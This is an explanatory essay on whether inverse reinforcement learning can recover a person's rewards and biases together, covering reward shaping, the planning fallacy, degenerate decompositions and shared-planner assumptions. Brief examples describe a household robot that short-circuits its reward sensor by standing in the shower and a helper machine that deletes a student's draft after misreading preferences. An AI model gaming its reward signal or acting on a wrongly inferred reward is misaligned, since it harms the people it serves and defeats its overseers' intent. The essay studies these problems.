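# Which assumptions make it possible to learn a person's biases and rewards together

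## Rewards, planners and what it means to identify them

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour by finding a reward that would explain that behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning for tasks whose reward nobody knows how to write down, and economists have long worked on almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

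Both fields usually assume that the person being observed chooses rationally, apart from some noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that ignores these will misread some of them as preferences. An obvious remedy is to learn how the person decides and what the person wants at the same time. Whether this can work depends on what else the observer assumes.

### The parts of a task

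Suppose a student has thirty evenings to write a twenty-page paper. Each evening the student either writes or rests. An evening of writing usually produces a page but sometimes produces nothing. The task is sequential because each evening's choice changes the situation the student faces the next evening.

The *state* is the situation on a given evening, here the number of evenings left and the number of pages missing. The *actions* are writing and resting. The *transition probabilities*, written $T(s'|s,a)$, give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, for instance the chance that an evening's work turns ten missing pages into nine. States, actions and transition probabilities make up the *world model* $w$, which describes how the task really works but not what anyone wants from it.

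The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ represents what the student wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. It might assign a small positive number to taking an evening off, a negative one to writing after midnight, and a large positive one to handing the paper in on time. The student is the *demonstrator*, the person whose behaviour the observer sees. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ describes that behaviour as the probability that the demonstrator picks each action in each state.

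The *planner* connects these. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, define it as a function $D$ that takes a world model and a reward function and returns a policy:

$$\pi = D(w, r).$$

The planner $D$ includes everything about how the demonstrator decides: how far ahead they look, how steeply they discount the future, how often they take an action they didn't intend, and what they wrongly believe. A student who overestimates their writing speed faces the same world model as one who estimates it accurately, but has a different planner.

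The reward is the part worth learning because it can stay the same when the situation changes. If the university moves the deadline, the old policy is of little use, but a good planner can use the old reward to produce a new policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, tie this to economist Robert Lucas's 1976 point that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do. An observer who wants to predict behaviour under new conditions therefore needs the person's actual reward, because a different reward that reproduces the old behaviour may not predict the new behaviour.

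### The two usual planners

Standard inverse reinforcement learning fixes $D$ in advance and solves for $r$. The simplest choice of $D$ is the *optimal planner*. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward a demonstrator can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing perfectly ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

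The value of an action, written $Q$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. This future value is averaged over the states the action may lead to and multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The optimal planner computes $Q$ and picks the action with the highest value in each state.

Real people in the same state do different things on different days, and a planner that always picks one best action cannot account for that. Hence *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more probable but none is impossible:

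$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favors actions with higher value. With $\beta = 1$, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and an action worth three units more is about 20 times as likely. As $\beta$ grows, the policy approaches the optimal one, and at $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random.

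A related planner replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version, so that the demonstrator accounts for the randomness of their own future choices. Economists derive this version by assuming that the person responds to passing influences the observer cannot see, such as a friend's phone call, while machine-learning researchers derive it by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts give identical choice probabilities when their scales match, so no amount of behaviour could distinguish them.

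### What stays open when the planner is known

If an observer can watch a person indefinitely, the frequency of each action in each state converges to the person's true policy. The remaining question is which rewards are possible given the policy, the world model and the planner. The reward is *identified* if only one is possible, ignoring differences that don't matter for the intended use. It is *partially identified* if some rewards are ruled out but several remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose the natural test that an ambiguity does not matter if every remaining reward leads to the same result in the application.

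Cao and colleagues show by counting that a policy can't fully determine the reward function, even when the observer has the right planner. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to one. The student's task has 600 states (thirty evenings times twenty page counts) and two actions, so the observer needs 1,200 numbers but has only 600, which leaves one missing for each state.

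Those missing numbers have a precise form. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a *potential*, to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential shaping*, which adds the discounted potential of the state the demonstrator enters and subtracts the potential of the state they leave. With $r'$ in the Bellman equation, the value of every action becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking and the gaps between their values stay the same. The Boltzmann formula uses only those gaps. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that shaping and multiplication by a positive number preserve the optimal policy in every task, and that no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve it without further knowledge of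 the task. For the smoothed planner, Kang states that two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for Boltzmann rationality.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. If $\Phi$ equals the same number $c$ everywhere, shaping adds $(\gamma - 1)c$ to every reward. This is harmless in a task that runs forever or for a fixed number of steps, since every course of action gains equally. But it matters when the demonstrator decides when to stop. For example, if the student is free once the paper is submitted, a bonus for every evening before submission rewards delay.

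Whether an observer can identify the scale of the rewards depends on the planner. Doubling all rewards doesn't change how an optimal demonstrator behaves, but it makes the choices of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known $\beta$ less random. Observers seldom know $\beta$, though, and without it they can't tell large rewards with a lot of noise from small rewards with little noise. This doesn't matter for finding the best policy for that one person, but it would matter if somebody wanted to weigh the student's reward against a flatmate's.

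An optimal demonstrator's behaviour leaves the reward far more ambiguous than shaping and scale alone would. Their policy shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much. As Cao and colleagues point out, the observer could explain it by assigning any positive reward to the chosen action and zero to the rest, or by assigning the same reward to everything, since all behaviour would then be optimal. Occasional mistakes therefore help the observer, as long as they follow the Boltzmann formula, because their frequency shows how much reward the demonstrator loses by making them.

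### Why shaping can mislead

As long as the world stays the same, a shaped reward is as good as the true one. But the formula contains the transition probabilities $T$, so the cancellation works only for the $T$ under which the observer learned the reward.

A student is at a crossroads where left leads to the library and right leads to a café. The student's true reward is 10 for an evening in the library and 0 for everything else. If we ignore discounting and give the library a potential of 10, the shaped reward is 10 for turning left and 0 for being in the library. Turning left is best under both rewards. If the library and the café then swap buildings, turning right is best under the true reward, but turning left is still best under the shaped reward and takes the student to the café for the evening.

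Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on simulated agents. Their algorithm trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from a learner's and extracts a reward from the classifier's score. In one experiment, the expert had to go around a wall on the left to reach a goal, and the experimenters then moved the gap to the right. New agents trained on rewards that could depend on both state and action followed the old path into the wall. They reached the goal consistently only when the reward depended on the state alone. On small random tasks with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward, while the state-action version recovered a shaped one that did barely better than random choice under new transition probabilities. In a harder test, the experimenters disabled and shrank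 two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The state-only reward got the robot moving again, but its score of about 130 was far below the 315 achieved with the true reward.

Fu and colleagues guarantee that restricting the reward to states removes shaping, but only if the true reward ignores actions and the states meet a condition on how they connect. A student who likes having pages but hates typing them fails the first condition. Economists more often fix the reward of one action in every state, say at zero, and solve for the others. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, which seems right for prediction in an unchanged world but too generous otherwise. If that action is not in fact worth zero everywhere, the method returns a shaped version of the true reward, with the same defect as at the crossroads. The problem is worse if the reward may also depend on the next state.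 Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits the old world perfectly can then take any average value for the actions whose consequences have changed.

### When the error runs in one direction

So far we have assumed that the observer has the right planner. That is doubtful with people, and the student's paper is a good example. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, excluding four who had not finished when the records ended two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave assuming everything went as badly as possible. The *planning fallacy* is this tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan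 while knowing that similar projects ran late.

The student with thirty evenings might make an error of about the same proportion, expecting the paper to take 14 evenings when it will take 23. The student then rests for 16 evenings, writes hard for 14, and misses the deadline. Suppose an observer knows the true transition probabilities and assumes Boltzmann rationality. The observer sees the student keep resting from the eighth evening on, although each evening off considerably lowers the chance of finishing on time, and concludes that the student values rest more than the deadline. In the last two weeks the student writes late into the night when the deadline is already out of reach, so the observer has to explain the work by some other reward, such as a taste for writing at night. The observer therefore infers that the student doesn't care about the deadline and has preferences that change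 during the month, from liking leisure in the first half to liking lost sleep in the second.

Random error would not do this, because under the Boltzmann formula the best action is always the most frequent one, and slips in various directions cancel out as the observations accumulate. The planning fallacy changes which action is most frequent, so more observations only make the observer surer of the wrong answer. The observer can't rely on a poor fit to reveal the mistake either. Cao and colleagues prove, for the smoothed planner, that for every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability there is a reward that reproduces it exactly. In a single task, a wrong reward can therefore account for all of the bias.

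Knowing only that a person has some bias does not help much. Shah and colleagues, who use a similar student as their example, ask how an observer could tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Buehler and colleagues could identify an error because they had asked for a prediction beforehand, which behaviour alone does not provide. Guessing the bias is also risky. If the observer attributes the student's conduct to hyperbolic discounting, an excessive weight on immediate rewards, the student seems to enjoy the late nights. Shah and colleagues imagine a machine that tries to help by deleting the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. The direction of the planning error is also less settled than the thesis study suggests. *Self-regulation of time*, a paper on time estimation in academic work,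 notes that researchers disagree on whether people generally underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take.

An observer can learn the planner from the data, along with the reward, instead of guessing it. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that if the planner can be any function, any reward can be reconciled with any behaviour. Methods that try to learn both therefore rely on one or more of five assumptions: the demonstrator plans in the same way across many tasks, the observer already knows the reward in some of those tasks, the demonstrator is close to optimal, the biases belong to a known family, and simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

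## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Once an observer knows the student's policy $\pi$ and the world model $w$, they still have to divide the policy into a planner $D$ and a reward $r$. A pair $(D, r)$ that reproduces the policy, so that $D(w,r) = \pi$, is a *decomposition* of it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any reward can appear in a decomposition.

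### The theorem and its proof

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $r$, there is a planner $D$ such that $D(w,r) = \pi$.

For any reward $r$, some planner produces the observed policy $\pi$. To prove this, let $D$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. They add a converse for planners: a planner fits the observed policy if it produces that policy from at least one reward. A planner that always outputs "rest" can't produce the behaviour of a student who sometimes writes, so behaviour rules out some planners, but it doesn't rule out any reward.

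The proof is short because the definition of a planner does not require the policy to serve the reward. Excluding planners that ignore the reward would not be enough to separate biases from preferences, even though hardly anyone's behaviour is wholly unconnected to what they want, because other false explanations fit the behaviour equally well.

### Three false explanations of one evening

The smallest task that involves a choice has one state and two actions. Here the state is the last evening before the deadline, and the actions are writing and resting. Writing is worth 0.6 to the student and resting 0.2. The student plans well and writes. All four explanations below predict this choice.

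| Explanation | Planner | Reward for writing | Reward for resting | Best action under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | picks the action with the highest reward | 0.6 | 0.2 | writing |
| Indifferent planner | writes whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | either |
| Greedy planner | picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | writing |
| Sign flip | picks the action with the lowest reward | −0.6 | −0.2 | resting |

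The false ones are *degenerate decompositions*: they fit the behaviour perfectly, but their rewards are no guide to what the student wants.

The *indifferent planner* is the one from the proof. Its row could contain any two numbers, and zeros are the simplest choice. Someone who believed this explanation and wanted to help the student would have no reason to choose one action over another.

The *greedy planner* looks only at the immediate reward, and its partner is a reward that pays 1 for whatever the demonstrator did:

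$$r_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ chooses } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The chosen action has the highest reward in every state, so the greedy planner reproduces the policy. This explanation assumes that people never make mistakes. It correctly ranks writing above resting here only because the student chose well. If the student had misjudged the work and rested, the reward for resting would be 1. Website operators make a similar error when they count every click as a sign of interest. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes an experiment that found "negative engagement". People were clicking more because they had trouble finding what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would make things harder to find.

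The *sign flip* starts from any decomposition and reverses both halves. For a planner $D$, define $-D$ as the planner that treats every reward as if it were its negative, $(-D)(w,r) = D(w,-r)$. If its input is $-r$, the two minus signs cancel:

$$(-D)(w,-r) = D(w,r) = \pi.$$

The flip also works on the true decomposition, whatever biases the true planner contains. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to the greedy pair as well, which gives a demonstrator that always does what it likes least. The flip of the true decomposition is the more dangerous of the two, because it contains all the information about what the student wants, with the sign reversed. A machine optimising the flipped reward would keep the student from writing.

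Opposite rewards can fit the same action even when the demonstrator isn't perversely seeking out what it hates, as an example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this situation, and under either explanation Alice acts rationally on her estimate. The explanations also differ in how Alice estimates Bob's hand, which is part of her planner.

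In everyday cases, two different errors are often plausible. A reader commenting on the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and might prefer not to, but can't wake up without it. An observer who accepts that this person's behaviour and preference differ has to explain why a parallel story about heroin is wrong. People would show every sign of wanting heroin once they had tried it, so perhaps they are mistaken not to try it. Both stories can fit everything people do.

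### Why more observation does not help

Ordinarily, when two hypotheses fit the data, the remedy is to collect more data until they disagree. Decompositions of the same policy never disagree. Each of them predicts the policy, and the policy already covers what the demonstrator would do in every state. In Bayesian terms, two decompositions $(D,r)$ and $(D',r')$ both give the observed policy probability 1, so their relative probability after the observation is what it was before:

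$$\frac{P(D,r \mid \pi)}{P(D',r' \mid \pi)} = \frac{P(D,r)}{P(D',r')}.$$

The choice between planner-reward pairs that fit the behaviour then depends on the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann note that inferring the reward alone also requires a prior over planners, because the probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners and is undefined without one. Gorman and Armstrong point out that the planner and reward together contain strictly more information than the policy, since they determine the policy but the policy doesn't determine them.

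Asking the student doesn't solve the problem, because speech is also behaviour. The student might say "I should have started earlier" out of regret or to win sympathy. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that the result still applies after adding all of psychology, all of fiction and the policies of every living human. One simple explanation of any text is that its writer was fully rational and wrote it for effect, as a dishonest politician might. Words are evidence about preferences only if the observer has some idea of when people mean what they say.

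Two decompositions of a person's behaviour into biases and rewards can make the same predictions but imply opposite actions for anyone who wants to satisfy the reward, as the table shows. Physical theories that no observation could separate don't raise this problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite.

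Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this difficulty informally in 2015. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He considered even this problem wide open. In machine learning, a more accurate model is usually considered better, but an observer with a perfectly accurate model of the student could only use it to imitate the student, including the late nights. To do better than the student, a machine would have to identify which parts of the policy are mistakes, and making the model more accurate doesn't help with that. Christiano thought simple models of error were good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

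Looking inside the demonstrator can provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this works only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" actually represent those things, and a human brain has no labels. Even knowing the whole program may not settle what an agent prefers. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses the left button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses the right button until the switch is flipped again, and so on. The agent may want to press left, in which case flipping the switch resembles coercive brain surgery. It may want to press right, in which case flipping the switch releases it from an obligation. Or flipping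 the switch may change what it enjoys.

### How this differs from ambiguity under a known planner

Even with the right planner, an observer can't fully determine the reward, as the earlier discussion of shaping showed. For an optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016) divide this ambiguity into two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

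*Representational unidentifiability* concerns only how the observer writes the reward down, meaning its scale and any number added equally to every state. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward in this category, which no experiment can rule out. They therefore define a method as successful if it recovers every non-constant reward up to shift and scale, whatever it returns for a demonstrator who is indifferent between all states.

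*Experimental unidentifiability* arises because the observer hasn't seen the demonstrator in enough situations. Behaviour in each environment narrows the set of possible rewards, and observing a new environment can narrow it further. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of well-chosen environments removes this ambiguity entirely if the observer may choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions.

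For example, after the two buildings are swapped, a student who wants the library turns right at the crossroads. An observer who knows the student is optimal can then rule out the shaped reward for turning left.

Armstrong and Mindermann add another source of unidentifiability, not knowing how rational the demonstrator is, and moving the library does not remove it. A student who minimises the negative of the true reward also turns right. The greedy explanation still works with a new reward for the new layout, and the indifferent planner can return a different policy there because the world model is one of its inputs. The ambiguity is also much larger than a choice of units. The rewards that fit the behaviour under a known planner share features, such as which action is best in each state, but they have nothing in common when the planner is unknown, because every reward then fits.

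### What it costs to act on the wrong reward

A machine that must act without knowing the reward might still look for a cautious policy, one that does tolerably well whatever the student wants. There is a limit to how well it can do. Let $V_r(\sigma)$ be the total reward, measured by $r$, that the machine can expect from following policy $\sigma$. Its *regret* is how far this falls short of the best possible:

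$$\text{Reg}(\sigma, r) = \max_{\sigma'} V_r(\sigma') - V_r(\sigma).$$

The bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, is that for every policy $\sigma$

$$\max_{r} \text{Reg}(\sigma, r) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\sigma',\, r} \text{Reg}(\sigma', r).$$

Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

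The proof pairs a reward with its opposite. Let $r$ be the reward with the widest gap between the best policy's value $M$ and the worst policy's value $m$. That gap, $M - m$, is the greatest possible regret. Suppose the machine's policy earns $v$ under $r$, so its regret is $M - v$. Under $-r$ every value changes sign, so the best policy earns $-m$, the machine earns $-v$, and its regret is $v - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Since every reward is compatible with the observed behaviour, the observer can't rule out the reward that gives the machine the larger regret.

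Suppose that on the student's last evening, writing is worth 1 and resting −1, or the reverse. A machine that arranges for the student to write has a regret of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. A machine that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem about the share of attainable reward that a policy loses. In one of its examples, the best an agent can do is alternate between two states and lose exactly half of that reward.

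The most cautious policy can at best limit its worst-case regret to half of $M - m$, and a machine that commits to one inferred reward may do much worse. If it infers the sign flip and maximises it, it chooses the worst policy for the student, and its regret can be the full $M - m$. However, the bound describes the worst case without measuring how likely that case is. Someone who thought the sign flip had a one-in-a-million chance of being true would expect to lose almost nothing to it, but that probability can't be learned from behaviour.

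Everitt and colleagues proved their theorem for a different problem, in which a machine receives its reward through a faulty channel. In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round. One reviewer, in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), objected that Armstrong and Mindermann claimed to introduce a theorem that Everitt and colleagues had already proved. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer wrote that the planner plays the same part as the faulty channel and that carrying the result over took little work. The reviewer thought the paper's real contribution was the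 proof that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

The claim about the regret bound seems right, and the final paper credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues. A faulty channel distorts each state's reward separately, while a planner can respond to the whole reward function at once. Planners are therefore more flexible, but the pairing of opposite rewards works in both set-ups.

Everitt and colleagues also ask what would help, and all their positive results assume that some states are free of faults and that only a limited number of the others are affected. Assumptions about the planner can improve the worst case in the same way, by shrinking the set of possible rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing whatever performs best under the least favourable reward in the remaining set. This helps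 little when the set contains every reward along with its negative, and helps more as assumptions remove some of them.

### How far the comparison with Hume holds

David Hume observed in 1739 that no set of facts about what is entails a conclusion about what ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of this, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward as the "ought". Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, applies the same idea to every method that learns values from human data. A person who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and Spizzirri argues that we cannot tell these apart by collecting more behavioural data.

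The two arguments have the same form. In both, the conclusion contains something the premises lack, and only an extra assumption can supply it, not more premises of the same sort.

But "the student wants to hand the paper in" seems to be a fact about the student. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" arises only when someone concludes from it that the student ought to get help. A whim and a misunderstanding, two of Spizzirri's examples, are different states of mind, and distinguishing them requires no moral premise. Facts about Alice's inner workings could show which Alice is playing, provided one knew how to read them, whereas no fact could close Hume's gap if Hume was right.

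The comparison is closer for anyone who doubts that preferences are facts to be discovered. According to the post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, people ascribe preferences to one another at least partly in order to satisfy them, not just to predict behaviour. If so, calling the student's idle fortnight a mistake is partly a decision about which of the student's inclinations deserve support. The example of the agent with two buttons supports this view, since there seems to be nothing left to discover about the agent. The theorem shows that behaviour underdetermines the reward, but that would be true whether rewards were hidden facts or judgements, so it doesn't settle the question.

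### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption about the reward or the planner *normative* if observation cannot establish it and it lets a method favour good decompositions over bad ones. Armstrong's examples include "people are at least weakly rational" and the claim that a particular instance of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, is a bias rather than a taste. Gorman and Armstrong add one so obvious that nobody would think to write it down: someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is not a good thing. They compare such assumptions to the labels in training examples.

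Spizzirri objects that assuming a framework and fitting its parameters to data only moves the gap. That is true, but it's no reason to stop, because people evidently do the same when they judge one another's wants and errors, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong therefore rejects both the view that nobody can know what anyone wants and the view that the theorem is an irrelevant curiosity.

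The more such assumptions a method needs, the greater an obstacle the theorem is. In the discussion under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader argued that very few are needed. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, but could have stabbed themselves instead. The flipped rewards imply that the reader wanted the stabbing, and a constant reward implies indifference, so the reader argued that this one example rules them all out. Armstrong agreed that particular false rewards are easy to reject. Assuming that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational rules out the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations, and assuming that one apparent preference is genuine rules out the flip of the true decomposition. But a vast number of other rewards remain, and Armstrong thought that ruling them out would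 take as much information as writing the true reward by hand. The reader replied that most of the harmful ones would be ruled out long before that point. Neither had a count of the assumptions needed, and the theorem doesn't provide one. An assumption must rule out all three degenerate decompositions to succeed, but even then it may permit a reward that nobody would want a machine to pursue.

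## One planner shared across many tasks

Shah and colleagues trace the false explanations partly to the definition of a planner, which allows a demonstrator to decide in a completely different way in each environment. Real people adapt their actions to their surroundings, but the way they decide presumably changes much less. Shah and colleagues therefore propose their Assumption 1: "The demonstrator plans in the same way for sufficiently similar environments."

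Suppose an observer watches $n$ tasks with world models $w_1, \dots, w_n$, unknown rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$. The assumption is that a single planner $D$ accounts for all of them:

$$\pi_i = D(w_i, r_i) \quad \text{for every task } i.$$

The planner has to take the world model as an input here, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann consider a single environment and use a planner that takes only a reward.

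Shah and colleagues assume that the planner is the same in every task but let the reward differ, as when the student has a paper due one week and guests coming the next. The observer then has to infer the reward for each task. Other researchers also assume a shared planner, but they keep the reward fixed and change the transition probabilities, as when the library and the café swap buildings. They assume more, because the observer must also know that the student still wants the same things.

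### Which false explanations survive

Varying the reward can rule out a planner that ignores it. The student spends two evenings in the same world, with the same options and consequences, and writes on one evening but rests on the other. A planner that ignores the reward would have returned the same policy both times, so it cannot explain both evenings. But this test requires two tasks with the same world model. If every world differs, a *lookup table* that lists each world next to the policy the student followed there fits all the observed behavior. The table counts as one planner, even though it ignores the reward.

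The greedy explanation survives whether or not the worlds differ, because each task may have its own reward.

Holding the reward fixed while the world changes has nearly the opposite effect. The greedy planner uses only the immediate reward $r(s,a)$, which doesn't depend on where an action leads. If the student turned left at the crossroads before the buildings swapped and turns right afterwards, a greedy planner could explain this only if left had the higher reward before the swap and right had it after. The reward is fixed, so a change of behaviour in the same state rules out the greedy planner. It doesn't rule out the lookup table, because the student has had only one reward throughout and the behaviour therefore can't show that the reward matters at all.

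An observer who sees both kinds of variation can rule out the greedy planner and the planner that ignores rewards, but not the sign flip. If $D$ and the rewards $r_i$ explain every policy, so do $-D$ and the rewards $-r_i$, as Shah and colleagues point out for an optimal demonstrator.

### One relabelling for every task

The sign flip is one case of a more general ambiguity. Let $\varphi$ be any invertible map on reward functions, meaning a rule that turns each reward function into another and that can be undone. Multiplying every reward by −1 is such a rule, and so is exchanging the numbers for writing and resting. Now define a new planner that first undoes the map and then plans exactly as the student does:

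$$D'(w, R) = D\big(w, \varphi^{-1}(R)\big).$$

If we give this planner the relabelled reward $\varphi(r_i)$ in each task, it returns the observed policy:

$$D'\big(w_i, \varphi(r_i)\big) = D\big(w_i, \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(r_i))\big) = D(w_i, r_i) = \pi_i.$$

The calculation works for any number of tasks, and $D'$ is a single planner, so the relabelled explanation satisfies Assumption 1, just as the true explanation does.

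Suppose that on two evenings the student can write, rest or tidy the flat. These actions are worth 6, 2 and 1 on the first evening, when the paper is due, and 1, 5 and 2 on the second. The student picks the best action each time, writing on the first evening and resting on the second. All four explanations in the table predict this.

| Explanation | Shared planner | First evening: write, rest, tidy | Second evening: write, rest, tidy | Best actions under these rewards |
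|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | takes the action with the highest reward | 6, 2, 1 | 1, 5, 2 | write, then rest |
| Sign flip | takes the action with the lowest reward | −6, −2, −1 | −1, −5, −2 | tidy, then write |
| Rotation | finds the highest reward and takes the action listed just before it | 1, 6, 2 | 2, 1, 5 | rest, then tidy |
| Constants | writes if everything is worth 0, rests if everything is worth 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | any, on both evenings |

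Refuting the planner that ignores rewards achieves little, as the last row shows. The planner in that row responds to the reward but uses it only as a label for the evening. The student in that row has no preference between the three actions on either evening, as the refuted explanation also implied.

Sharing a planner does help if the observer has already narrowed down the candidates. Suppose the only candidates are a planner that always maximises reward and one that always minimises it. If the observer explains the two evenings separately, each has two possible explanations, so the pair has four, and two of these get one evening right and the other backwards. Assuming a shared planner leaves only two explanations for the pair, and still only two for twenty tasks, where separate planners would allow about a million combinations. Any further evidence that shows whether the person is maximising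 or minimising in one task then settles the question for all of them.

With no such restriction, sharing a planner rules out very little, because $\varphi$ doesn't have to treat similar rewards alike. It can leave the first evening's reward as it is and flip the second. A list of rewards is consistent with some shared planner unless it assigns the same reward to two tasks that have the same world model but different policies. This is because a planner is a function from a world model and a reward to a policy. As long as no input appears with two different outputs, we can define the planner to return the observed policy for each observed input and anything elsewhere.

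The relabelling can differ between worlds, because the planner takes the world as an input. It must be the same in all worlds only if the observer knows which tasks share a reward. In that case, if the student's behaviour differs between rewards, every remaining explanation is a single relabelling of the truth, at least on the observed tasks. A shared planner alone cannot narrow the explanations further.

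*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes ambiguity as the set of reward transformations that an observer cannot detect from behaviour. These are the shaping transformations when the observer knows the planner and it is smoothed, but they include every invertible transformation when the observer knows only that the tasks share a planner.

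### Two environments and a known planner

Cao and colleagues prove that if two demonstrators have the same reward but face sufficiently different environments, their policies identify the reward up to an added constant. But they assume that the observer knows the planner completely, including its inverse temperature $\beta$ and the discount factor $\gamma$.

In the crossroads example, suppose the smoothed planner with $\beta = 1$ describes the student, and ignore discounting. Let $x$ be how much more the student enjoys turning left than turning right, and $y$ how much more an evening in the library is worth than one in the café. While the library is on the left, the log-odds of turning left are $x + y$. After the swap they are $x - y$. If the student turns left 88 per cent of the time before the swap and 12 per cent afterwards, the log-odds are about 2 and −2. The only solution is $x = 0$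 and $y = 2$, so the student wants the library and doesn't care about the turn. Before the swap, the observer knew only that $x + y = 2$, so the shaped reward with $x = 2$ and $y = 0$ fitted equally well.

In longer tasks the value of a state depends on everything that may happen later, so it can differ between the environments. Let $v(s)$ be the value of state $s$ to the demonstrator. Under the smoothed planner, the reward satisfies

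$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s').$$

One environment does not constrain $v$ at all, which is the shaping ambiguity again. A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with its own policy, transition probabilities and values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, so $n$ states and $k$ actions give $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, one value per state in each environment. Cao and colleagues call the environments *value-distinguishing* if these equations determine the values up to a constant.

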